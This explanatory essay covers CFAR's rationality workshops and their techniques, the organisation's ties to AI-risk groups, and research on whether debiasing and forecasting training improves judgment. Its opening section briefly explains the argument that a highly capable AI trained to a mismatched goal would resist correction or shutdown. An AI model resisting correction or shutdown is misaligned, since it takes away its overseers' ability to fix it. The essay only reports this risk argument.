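# Rationality training as a way to reduce existential risk from AI, and the dispute over where AI-risk organisations should put their effort

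## What is rationality training, and how did it become tied to AI risk?

Rationality training aims to help people form truer beliefs and reach their goals more reliably. Its best-known provider is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a small non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that has run residential workshops, with interruptions, since 2012. CFAR grew out of a group of people who thought that advanced artificial intelligence might destroy humanity, and for years many of the people who taught its classes and raised its money also worried about AI. People disagree about whether this training makes such a disaster less likely, and about whether those who fear the disaster should spend their time teaching at all.

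Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The argument for taking it seriously starts with how AI systems are made. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing out its goals, so it may end up pursuing something slightly different from what they intended. People can notice and fix the mismatch in a weak system, but they may not get the chance with one that plans better than any human, since correction or shutdown would get in the way of nearly any goal it had. Mismatches could also grow once AI systems design their successors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Curve Bends You* (2026) that alignment, the job of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, is one of the hardest tasks to hand over to an AI, because each mistake gets larger from one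 system to the next. AI safety work is research, policy or support work intended to reduce existential risk from AI.

People inside the AI companies share some of the fear. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reported from a conference in Berkeley that one lab leader had become substantially more worried about the labs losing control. Estimates of the danger vary widely, and people who agree on the danger can still disagree about what to do. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute where much of this history starts, puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percent. But he calls the people campaigning to pause AI "bad people", as Shapira records in *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*.

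### True beliefs and achieved goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI researcher whose essays lie behind much of the CFAR curriculum, distinguished two kinds of rationality in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009). Epistemic rationality means systematically making your beliefs more accurate. If you wrongly believe there is a bookcase across the room, you will walk over to get a book and be disappointed. Instrumental rationality means systematically achieving what you value, whatever that is. People can have the first without the second, as when many people hold accurate beliefs about exercise but never exercise.

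The mathematical standard for beliefs is probability theory. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a well-known experimental finding that people sometimes rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more likely than "Bill plays jazz". That cannot be right, because every accountant who plays jazz is a person who plays jazz, so P(A) ≥ P(A and B). The standard for actions is decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected value, meaning the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can do these calculations for most real problems, as Yudkowsky concedes, so the appeal of training is that it is supposed to teach habits that bring people's thinking somewhat closer to these standards.

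Psychologists call systematic errors like the one about Bill cognitive biases, and measures to reduce them debiasing. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical account of the movement that formed around Yudkowsky, describes the movement's founding idea as a bet that people could systematically overcome the biases Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had documented. "Bet" seems the right word, because evidence that a bias exists doesn't show that anyone can train it away.

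CFAR has always pursued two aims, which its staff took from Yudkowsky's essays. CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops* lists them as "Form true beliefs" and "Achieve one's goals".

### Inside a workshop

About 25 guests attend a CFAR workshop, which usually starts on a Wednesday evening and lasts four and a half days at a large shared venue, with a dozen or so staff and volunteers. Anna Salamon, who has led CFAR for much of its history, writes in *More details on CFAR's new workshops* that guests have roughly eight hours of class a day, with about eight guests in most classes. Breakfast starts at eight, scheduled activities run until about nine at night, and guests generally share bedrooms. The median guest is 25, according to CFAR. Workshops cost between $1,900 and $4,900 depending on income, and anyone who leaves dissatisfied can get a refund.

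A participant in the January 2026 workshop near Austin, Texas, described the classes in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*. In the better ones, an instructor gave practical examples for about twenty minutes, and then participants practised in pairs with a worksheet for about forty. One session, held in a barn, was for doing odd things or things people had been putting off. Participants also gathered in circles of three, with blankets, in a warm cabin, and some cried.

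One activity at the new workshops goes by the name of Questing. For about ten minutes one guest, the "hero", works on whatever they like while a "sidekick" helps at the hero's direction, and then they swap; in November 2025 this went on for three and a half hours. The Australian guest reckoned that talking through research problems with instructors during Questing had saved at least twenty hours of work. (This is one person's own estimate, and the same person added that the help was closer to professional advice and was probably available elsewhere.)

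After CFAR's workshops returned, a reader asked why it ran retreats rather than weekly courses, individual coaching or experiments with clearly measurable results. An instructor replied that people need about two days to settle in, and that they think differently when others around them are practising the same habits. The instructor said that creating this kind of company describes the project better than "individual rationality training" does. If so, testing the techniques one at a time could miss much of the benefit, but it is also hard to distinguish the benefit of a CFAR workshop from that of any good retreat with thoughtful strangers.

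### Three techniques

*Trigger-action plans* attach a small action to a specific cue. For example, someone who wants more exercise but always takes the lift at work might plan to glance at the stairs when their hand touches the metal of the front door. The cue should be unmistakable, and "when I go inside" is a bit too vague for a beginner. The action should take almost no willpower. CFAR's instructors used to suggest taking the stairs as the action, until they followed up with participants and found that some had instead learned to touch the door handle and then feel guilty in the lift.

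The technique is a version of what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called implementation intentions, or if-then plans, and it has the best research behind it of the three. A meta-analysis of 94 studies, with 8,461 participants, found that people who made these plans did better than control groups by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, a sizeable effect. The studies tested if-then plans in general, not CFAR's class, and following through on a plan is a different skill from judging whether the plan is any good.

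*Goal factoring* means breaking an activity down into the purposes it serves and then looking for an easier way to serve them all. CFAR's handbook chapter *Goal Factoring* gives the example of Valentine Smith, a CFAR co-founder who was also teaching students and had come to resent the hours spent grading. Smith listed the purposes of grading, which included giving the students feedback, finding out how well the teaching worked, motivating the class, and showing that the teacher cared. Smith then applied the "button test", which involves imagining a magic button that would deliver everything on the list without any grading. Hesitating to press it suggests that the list is incomplete. Smith hesitated and added to the list. After brainstorming replacements, Smith had the students mark their own work during the test. They solved a problem in black pen, put the black pen away, and corrected the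 answer in red from a solution on the board. This gave them faster feedback and eliminated most of Smith's grading. CFAR did not derive the method from any particular body of psychological research, and its handbook labels the evidence "Anecdotally strong".

*Double crux* is a technique for working through disagreements. In *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien describes two people who disagree about a statement A looking for another statement B, about which they also disagree, and which could change either person's mind about A. Suppose two parents disagree about whether their school should require uniforms, and B is "uniforms reduce bullying". If the parent in favour would give up the idea on learning that uniforms don't reduce bullying, and the parent against would accept it on learning that they do, then B is the double crux. The parents can then look into bullying instead of arguing about uniforms.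 Sabien counts it as success if they agree that the answer about bullying would settle the question of uniforms, even if neither has changed their mind yet.

Sabien also calls the method preliminary and notes that nobody has formally studied it. A reader of the chapter complained that some rationalists, arguing over whether a surgeon was operating correctly, had searched their own minds for testable beliefs when none of them knew any medicine and a textbook would have helped more. The complaint seems fair but limited, since double crux can help people find the question that matters, even if they need other ways to answer it.

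### The organisations from 2000 to 2026

None of these techniques has anything in particular to do with AI. The connection came through people and money.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and in 2001 started a mailing list for discussing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote his essays on reasoning later, between 2006 and 2009. Readers call them the Sequences, and they later became a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning better, opened in 2009 and came to host the essays.

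Salamon joined the people working on AI risk in 2008. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she recalls that about twenty people were then doing the work of perhaps five full-time workers, and that most of them felt cut off from everyone around them. The Singularity Institute held its first rationality camps in 2011, and CFAR followed in 2012. Salamon worked on CFAR, at first at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people worried about AI a community that was less alien to them. A large majority of CFAR's donations up to 2020 came from donors concerned with AI risk. Salamon says they gave because CFAR recruited for the Singularity Institute's successor and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety efforts, or because they believed it would help in some other way.

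CFAR held its first workshop in May 2012, followed by shorter and longer "minicamps" in June and July. Its legal name was the Feynman Foundation until 10 July 2012, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. It ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020, and made AI safety its declared focus in 2016. About 1,900 guests have attended one of its longer programmes. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and narrowed its work to technical research. By July 2026, MIRI was gathering pledges for a march of 100,000 people on Washington against superintelligent AI, according to *Open Thread 443* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

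CFAR stopped running regular workshops in 2020. In September 2025, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced their return with a changed aim. It also asked people to call the organisation "A Center for Applied Rationality", so as not to claim to be the one canonical place for the subject. The announcement described the gap as about five years of hibernation, though Kingsley (2025), in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop*, lists four workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022 and a small trial at a summer camp in June 2025. Regular workshops resumed in California in November 2025, and one near Austin followed in January 2026.

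In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene) announced another workshop in the Bay Area, for 30 September to 4 October. On 3 December, Kingsley and pregreene (2026) advertised the next one, for 23 to 27 March 2027, and likened it to "other workshops we've been running recently". The autumn workshop therefore probably took place, although the phrase could instead refer to the two before it.

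### Whether it works, and whether it is worth doing

People who argue about this history often treat whether the training works and whether it was the best use of scarce effort as one question. Experiments and follow-up studies can address whether it works. They can test whether people who attend reason or act better afterwards than similar people who don't, and whether a skill practised on lifts and grading transfers to very different problems, such as judging how dangerous a new AI system is.

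Whether the programme was the best use of effort also depends on its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same people, time and money. When the whole field amounted to about five full-time workers, moving one of them from research to teaching would have used a fifth of its workforce. The opportunity cost has to be weighed against the programme's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

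Whether rationality training improves people's thinking is a separate question from whether it is a good way to reduce AI risk. A workshop might make every participant a better thinker and still do less to reduce AI risk than the research its instructors gave up to teach it. It might also teach nothing that lasts, but introduce one participant to a problem that they spend a career on and would otherwise never have worked on. In that case, the donors' money would have been well spent even though the training failed.

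## How could teaching people to think better reduce the risk from AI?

Teaching people to think better could reduce the risk from AI in at least four ways. It could bring new people into AI safety work, help those already in the field do better work, improve the judgment of those who build, fund or govern AI, or make the public more sensible about AI. Each of these depends on a series of events, and each is likely to fail at a different point.

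### Bringing in new people

Yudkowsky first tried to win people over to the problem of AI directly, but after "years of bogging down" he turned to creating rationalists instead. He wrote in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009) that many causes need supporters who are a little more rational than usual, and that MIRI was an extreme case. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account saying that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to overcome this.

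Someone might come to a workshop to procrastinate less or make better decisions, learn some techniques, and over dinner meet people who work on AI risk. They might find the argument convincing, perhaps because they have got better at following arguments to strange conclusions, and eventually leave their job to work on the problem. In *CFAR – Second Impression and a Bleg*, one participant described introducing people to the existential-risk community as part of CFAR's mission, alongside the teaching. A supporter who commented on Salamon's 2013 fundraising appeal, *Why CFAR?*, said that giving scholarships to people who wanted to do good meant that the other guests spent several days with them, and that the conversation was "extremely skewed" towards doing good.

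If so, the dinners might account for the recruiting, and the classes might not matter much. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined an experiment that could separate the two effects, although his subject was religion. A teacher gives a course on reasoning without hinting at religion, and five years later someone checks how many students have lost their faith compared with a control group. You could run the same experiment with AI if you also kept the students from dining with AI researchers. If the students ended up no more worried about AI than the control group, that would suggest that recruitment depends on the people they meet.

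The change of career is the step most likely to fail. An attendee who had really enjoyed CFAR's May workshop commented on Salamon's 2016 post, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, that they were "100% behind rationality as a project" but very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI. Some of the people who do switch would have switched anyway, since people who book a rationality workshop may well have heard about AI risk already.

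But recruitment can survive a lot of failures. Suppose that only one guest in a hundred changes career because of a workshop. At 25 guests a time, that takes four workshops, and a dozen staff and volunteers working four and a half days at each would spend 216 person-days, or about one working year. Preparation might multiply that several times, and it would still be cheap for a whole career. (The one in a hundred is made up, and nearly everything depends on it.)

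### Better work on AI risk

People who already work on AI risk could also benefit. A researcher who quickly notices that an approach is failing can drop it sooner. Two researchers who disagree about what makes an AI system dangerous could use double crux to find the question that divides them. Otherwise, they might spend years on projects with incompatible assumptions. CFAR tried some of this in 2015 in a three-week summer programme for promising mathematicians, which MIRI paid it $85,000 to run. CFAR's staff said that trying to produce AI risk scientists had changed how they taught reasoning in general.

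The weak point in this argument is that the skills may not transfer. People practise on everyday topics, such as school uniforms and the office lift, and then have to apply what they learned to questions that nobody has answered before. Psychologists have tested whether skills transfer in this way, and the results are too mixed for anyone to assume that they do.

Researchers also get little feedback. A chess player with a bad habit loses games, but a researcher with a bad theory of how to control superintelligent AI might not find out for decades, or might find out too late. One reader of Salamon's post complained that reality gives "extremely sparse feedback" on how well people think. Researchers can now test many of their ideas on working AI systems, which helps, but a method that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one. CFAR also had trouble with measurement. In 2015 its staff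 devised a before-and-after measure of participants' "strategic usefulness", but found it too unwieldy and "too interpersonally tricky" to use regularly.

Another argument for training AI safety researchers is that they might be wrong about what needs doing. A commenter on *Why CFAR?* called CFAR MIRI's "ultimate hedge", because if MIRI's whole mission turned out to be misguided, CFAR would have trained the people who noticed. Someone replied that CFAR was better seen as seeking "a fully generic bonus on paths unseen in advance". A hedge is of little use if it fails at the same time as the thing it protects. If CFAR's alumni read the same essays and have the same friends as MIRI's researchers, they may well miss the same mistakes. Someone answering on CFAR's behalf wrote that the main remedy for this was to bring in good thinkers with different starting views, and that doing so was a priority.

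### Better decisions by people in charge

Salamon asked readers in 2016 whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who had them. A few hundred people make most of the important decisions about AI, so making them slightly wiser could matter more than making thousands of others much wiser. For example, the head of an AI company who learned to notice wishful thinking might form a more accurate view of how dangerous a new system is and delay releasing it.

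You could also try to reach such people before they are in charge. CFAR helped run a summer programme for high-school students with great mathematical talent. *Why CFAR?* supported the programme by arguing that, judging from history, there was a significant chance that at least one key figure in the development of AI would have had exceptional maths results at school. Nobody knows which student that will be, so most of the teaching would go to people who end up doing something else.

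Adults have to want the training. Another reader of Salamon's post called this a "catch-22": the people who pay for help with their reasoning are already willing to change, and such people are scarce. Even if the head of an AI company attends and comes to see the danger clearly, they may still build a dangerous system because they expect a less careful competitor to build the same thing a few months later. Training seems most likely to fail at this point, because better judgment about the risk doesn't remove the pressure to compete.

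### A more sensible public

"Raising the sanity waterline" was Yudkowsky's phrase for improving everyone's reasoning until certain mistakes disappear. People who apply this idea to AI hope that voters, journalists and officials who can weigh an unprecedented danger will neither dismiss it nor panic, and will support better policies.

Most of the benefit of teaching people to reason well will go to causes other than AI. Someone who learns to reason well might decide to campaign for legal marijuana, one of Yudkowsky's examples, and never think about AI again. Yudkowsky thought this was fine, because other causes would be teaching people too, and some of their students would end up caring about AI. The causes could share their teaching material, as long as each was willing not to argue for its own importance while using it. If a group took advantage of this arrangement by never telling its recruits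 about the other projects, Yudkowsky suggested that the others could stop mentioning that group in the shared material.

The obvious problem is reaching enough people. In late 2015 CFAR hoped to add around 1,000 alumni the following year, but only about 1,900 people have ever attended one of its longer programmes. Courses in schools and universities could reach many more, and CFAR helped develop one at Berkeley with the Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter. But changing how a whole population reasons would probably take decades, and AI companies are moving much faster than that.

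### The claim that reasoning is the bottleneck

None of this shows whether better reasoning is what AI safety most lacks. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) claimed that efforts to make AI safe were held back more by "our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorse or act on AI safety. Collective epistemology is how well a group works out what is true, which depends on how well its members think and on whether they can disagree openly and learn from each other. CFAR adopted the claim as a planning assumption, though Salamon added that not every staff member necessarily believed it.

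The argument for rationality training is that making AI safe is an unsolved research problem. "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there," Salamon wrote. If that's right, persuading many people to adopt CFAR's opinions wouldn't solve the problem, and it might make things worse, since a popular mistake is harder to correct. CFAR therefore wanted to teach people who might make progress themselves, including AI researchers, students planning their careers around doing the most good, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

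Salamon offered little direct evidence that good reasoning was scarcer than money, staff or political support. She said CFAR's staff had looked for an extremely competent group that had everything covered and hadn't found one. That may well be true, but it doesn't show which of these was scarcest.

How much better thinking helps also depends on the task. A few clear thinkers may be enough to solve a mathematical problem, but passing a law usually takes many supporters, most of whom don't need original ideas about AI. MIRI is trying to attract many supporters by gathering pledges for a march on Washington. Even if Salamon was right about a small research field in 2016, the same argument may not apply to a political campaign in 2026.

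### "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting"

Salamon summed up the plan in a slogan that contrasted "signal-boosting", or spreading a message as widely as possible, with "Brier-boosting", or helping people make more accurate judgments, whatever they conclude. The second term comes from the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts.

A forecast's score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast whether a company will release a new AI model by June, and it does. The one who said 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the one who said 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, so the more confident forecaster did better. If the company hadn't released the model by June, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.36, and the more cautious forecaster would have done better.

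Over many forecasts, the best policy is to give the probability you believe. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, someone who always says 0.8 will average a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Someone who always says 0.6 will average 0.20, which is worse, and so will someone who always claims to be certain the event will happen. Exaggeration and timidity worsen the score equally in this example, which makes it a good symbol for people who are trying not to exaggerate.

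As a slogan it has a flaw, which a reader named Jonah Sinick pointed out: since lower is better, boosting your Brier score means getting worse. Sinick also had a more serious complaint, about small probabilities. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98, and someone who gave it one chance in a million scores almost exactly 1. The difference is only 0.02, although the second forecast was far worse. Sinick preferred a logarithmic score, in which the penalty is −ln(p) when an event given probability p happens. That gives 4.6 for the first forecast and 13.8 for the second. People who argue about AI often disagree about whether the chance of disaster is substantial, small or negligible, so this is exactly the kind of difference they would want a score to pick up. (No score can settle the question of extinction itself, since nobody would be left to keep score. People can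 only test their forecasts on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.)

Good thinking includes coming up with ideas as well as answering questions accurately. A forecaster with a perfect Brier score might never think of a new way to make AI safe. Another reader, Alyssa Vance, guessed that people around CFAR would be more effective if they practised coming up with hypotheses. A friend of Vance's proposed founding a country in Antarctica by hauling in nuclear power plants and melting the ice. Vance thought the idea was stupid, but about six months later the same friend came up with a profitable business plan and carried it out.

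### Is it better to know about thinking or about AI?

A sceptic might say that CFAR was teaching the wrong subject. The people most likely to make AI safer are those who know a lot about AI, and they must already think fairly well to have learned it. Someone who builds AI systems may also have fewer illusions about them than someone who only theorises. And if AI safety raises problems in ethics or the philosophy of mind, consulting philosophers, as hospitals consult medical ethicists, would make more sense than sending engineers on a course in general thinking skills.

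The usual reply to this strong objection is that people can be very good at their subject without examining their own reasoning. A clever student with demanding teachers can learn a great deal of mathematics without ever asking whether they are working on the right problem. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, Yudkowsky gives the examples of two religious Nobel laureates, Richard Smalley and Robert Aumann, and takes their religion to show that they had missed ideas basic enough for a single undergraduate course. This will not persuade readers who don't think religion is a mistake.

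Motivated reasoning is a better example. AI researchers have a motive to believe that their work is safe, because otherwise they might have to stop, and technical knowledge doesn't remove that temptation. But AI safety researchers have a motive to believe the opposite, because otherwise their jobs would be pointless. If rationality training helps people resist motivated reasoning, both groups need it.

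### Kahneman's textbook

People who defend general thinking skills sometimes tell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert who was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education.

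After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Fox how long similar teams had taken. Fox said that around 40% had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also thought this team was slightly below average. A few minutes later they carried on as if nothing had happened. The team finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left, and nobody ever used it.

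The most useful detail for CFAR's purposes is that Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Fox knew about the other teams but didn't connect them with this one until Kahneman asked, and nobody else in the room could have answered the question. So the story supports teaching experts to reason better, but not the idea that good reasoning can replace expertise. Yudkowsky makes the compatible point in *Planning Fallacy* that outsiders with relevant experience who know fewer details of a project often predict it better than the people planning it.

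Kahneman says that the episode led to the distinction between the "inside view", a forecast based on the details of your own plan, and the "outside view", one based on how similar projects turned out. The team hadn't yet learned this lesson when it ignored good advice about its own textbook on judgment, so people go too far when they take the story to show that training is hopeless.

It is also only one story, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke". Fox gave the figures from memory, and an earlier version of the story, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, puts the chance of failure at 50% instead of 40%.

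After Fox answered, the team had a much better forecast and nobody had a good argument against it, but they kept going anyway. This is more worrying for anyone who hopes to reduce AI risk by improving the judgment of powerful people, and an AI company has far more to lose by stopping than the team did.

The outside view may also be least useful where AI safety researchers most need it, which is in predicting what will happen if someone builds a superintelligent AI, because there are no past cases to compare. They can still use it to estimate how long their research will take, based on similar projects, and probably should.

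## Does training improve judgment, and does the improvement reach questions about AI?

For decades, psychologists had little success in training people out of their biases. Skill in one subject tended not to carry over to others. Weather forecasters, for example, are very good at judging the chance of rain but overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions. Doctors, like their patients, may prefer a different treatment when the same results are described as deaths rather than survivals.

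The US government paid for a new round of experiments after its intelligence analysts had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A commission reporting to the president found that the analysts had tended to discount evidence that Iraq had none. The money came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence services. Some of it went to training against particular biases, and some to a four-year forecasting tournament. The results were better than those of earlier experiments, but it is still unclear how far the improvements extend beyond the tests.

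### A detective game against bias

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared a computer game that took about an hour with a half-hour training video. Their first experiment dealt with three biases. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what you already think, and interpreting evidence to fit it. The fundamental attribution error is explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better. The bias blind spot is the belief that you are less biased than other people.

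In the game, the player is an amateur detective searching for a missing neighbour, and has to make decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player finds out how biased their own decisions were and practises on new problems. In one kind of problem, a baker replaces the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. The player has to test whether the honey was responsible. Leaving out the honey while keeping the margarine and brown flour is a better test than baking another cake with honey, which is the tempting choice.

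The experimenters assigned people at random to the game or the video, and 243 finished the session. They measured bias on a scale from 0 to 100 before the training, straight after it, and again online eight weeks later, when 196 people took part. The players' bias scores were 46% lower straight after the training and 35% lower after eight weeks. For people who watched the video, scores were 19% lower and then 20% lower. In a second experiment, with 238 people and three other biases, scores after twelve weeks were 24% lower for the game and 19% lower for the video.

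The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases. Viewers in the first experiment scored 69 out of 100 on a test of this straight afterwards, against 59 for the players, even though the players had become less biased. So people who have read a lot about biases, in the Sequences or elsewhere, aren't necessarily less prone to them.

The main weakness of the study by Morewedge and colleagues is that it had no untrained group for comparison. People may do better on a test of bias simply because they have taken a similar one before. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe another experiment in which some people watched a video that had nothing to do with bias. Eight weeks later they too were less biased, though they had improved less than people who played the games. So part of the reduction in bias in the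 first study probably came from practice with the tests.

### Do the effects last, and do they carry over?

Rationality training can't do much about AI without both retention, which means that a skill lasts after the training ends, and transfer, which means that people use it on problems unlike those they practised on. Someone who learned from the detective game to look for evidence against a theory would show transfer if they did the same, unprompted, when hiring an employee.

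Morewedge and colleagues found limited transfer. Their game covered three forms of confirmation bias, but eight weeks later players had also improved by 0.65 standard deviations on three forms it didn't cover. The people who had trained the players also gave the test, though, so players could guess what it was for.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested the same game in a more realistic setting. Business students at HEC Paris signed up to play it on different dates, and they also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Nobody told them the case was related to the game, and some solved it before they had played.

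In the case, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race. Racing would pay well unless the engine failed, and withdrawing would certainly be expensive. One chart of past engine failures seemed to show no clear connection with temperature. A second chart, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without failures. Anyone who compared the two could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The case is a disguised version of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

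Among the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, which was the wrong decision, against 58.8% of the 182 who had. Training therefore seems to have reduced the share who chose wrongly by about 13 percentage points, a relative reduction of 19%. The 19% figure appears in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the publishing society's website, but one version of the article has 29%, which doesn't fit its own percentages. Students who had played the training game six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played it eleven days earlier.

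Because the students chose their own dates, the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. The trained group did score higher on a short test of whether people stop to check their first answer, though the game may have caused that. To reduce the effect of students choosing their dates, the researchers looked separately at the 50 who had played within a day before or after solving the case. Half of the trained students in this group chose to race, against 86% of the untrained ones, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

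The game may also have just made students more cautious, which would have led them to the right answer in this case. Sellier and colleagues reply that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this didn't explain why fewer of them raced. This only partly answers the objection, because being unsure of an answer isn't the same as avoiding risk. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but they didn't write significantly more against it, and they gave no more attention to temperature, which was the point of the exercise. A second case in which racing was the better choice would have helped distinguish better judgment from greater caution. Becoming more cautious about everything wouldn't make AI developers better judges of what is dangerous, though people worried about AI might still welcome it.

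Korteling and colleagues searched for every study that either followed people for at least two weeks after training or tested transfer to a realistic problem without telling people what the test was for, and found twelve. Nearly all tested games or videos aimed at the same few biases, and none followed anyone for longer than twelve weeks. Only the racing case met their standard for transfer. They concluded that there was "currently insufficient evidence" that such training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

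They suspect that players learn a trick, such as looking for counterexamples when given a hypothesis, and otherwise think as they did before. They also misread the 19% from the racing case as the share of students who benefited, and called that share too low to be substantial. The correct share is even lower, about 13%. Their suspicion about tricks seems plausible, but a trick might be enough for someone who remembers it when they want their theory to be true.

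### Newer and longer training

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent summary of the evidence, covering 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education with 10,941 participants. Trained participants outperformed control groups by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. This is much less than the gains from the detective game, partly because those gains were measured against the same people's performance before training rather than against an untrained group.

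Even this figure may be too high. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. Researchers also seem to have published successes more readily than failures. The reviewers say it is still an open question whether the learning carries over outside the classroom. Their post about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, says that teaching people to think more clearly takes a lot of practice and immediate feedback.

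Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 American undergraduates, of whom 113 took a one-semester critical thinking course and the rest took other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule of reasoning with an easy case, had the students commit to it, and then spent the rest of the semester giving them harder cases in which they were likely to forget it. Some rules came with a rhyme, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses", which means that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

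One of the rules was to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort that is gone whatever you do next. Students rated an argument that broke this rule from 1 (no reason to accept the conclusion) to 7 (a very strong reason). At the start, both groups rated it at about 5.5. By the end of the semester, the trained students' average had fallen to 1.4, while the others' hadn't changed. The trained students improved on four of the five rules, including considering opportunity costs, by between 0.9 and 2 standard deviations compared with the other students. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely, which most of them had avoided from the start.

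Sixteen months later, the gains on those four rules were still between 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations on new questions. None of the studies of games had lasted nearly as long. But only 94 students answered the later survey, and only 28 of them had taken the course. Students had also chosen their own courses, one of the researchers had taught the training group, and each survey tested each rule with a single question, always in the same format. The team included two good arguments to check whether students had simply become more sceptical. The trained students still accepted these, although after sixteen months they rated one somewhat lower than other students did.

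The study closest to AI risk is *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 71 people who were estimating dangers such as floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism for the government of an unnamed European country, more than half of all such analysts there. After about forty minutes of training built around the same racing case, the analysts showed less confirmation bias, as did 118 students on courses about risk. The training helped the analysts even though they had started out less biased than the students, including on questions outside their work.

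Still, the study had no untrained group, and the second test came straight after the training. Nobody checked whether the analysts' estimates of real dangers became more accurate. To check that, researchers would need to collect many forecasts and wait for the outcomes.

### Forty-five minutes of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in the government's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, did this on a large scale. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. They could change their forecasts until a question closed, which took about a hundred days on average.

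The researchers assigned volunteers at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The most effective training lasted about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to take the outside view, which means starting with how often similar events had happened before. Kahneman's colleagues might have been more cautious about their textbook if they had done this. Forecasters also learned to average several estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence.

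Accuracy improved in both years. The project used an older version of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". On a question with two possible answers, this gives twice the score used earlier, so scores run from 0 to 2. The table shows average scores from the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

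| Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2) | Equivalent constant probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 | 56% |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 58% |
| In teams, untrained | 0.32 | 60% |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 | 63% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 69% |

Training raised the probability that forecasters assigned to the right answer by about two or three percentage points. That gain is small but good for 45 minutes of training, and it could be valuable to someone who makes hundreds of decisions. The benefit also lasted. Over the tournament's four years, the project's trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones, although the training never took more than an hour and they spent no more time forecasting.

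In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when people said they had compared the event with similar past ones. This evidence is self-reported, and people may have used that principle on easier questions, but the result fits what the trainers expected. Extra lessons on political science had no clear benefit.

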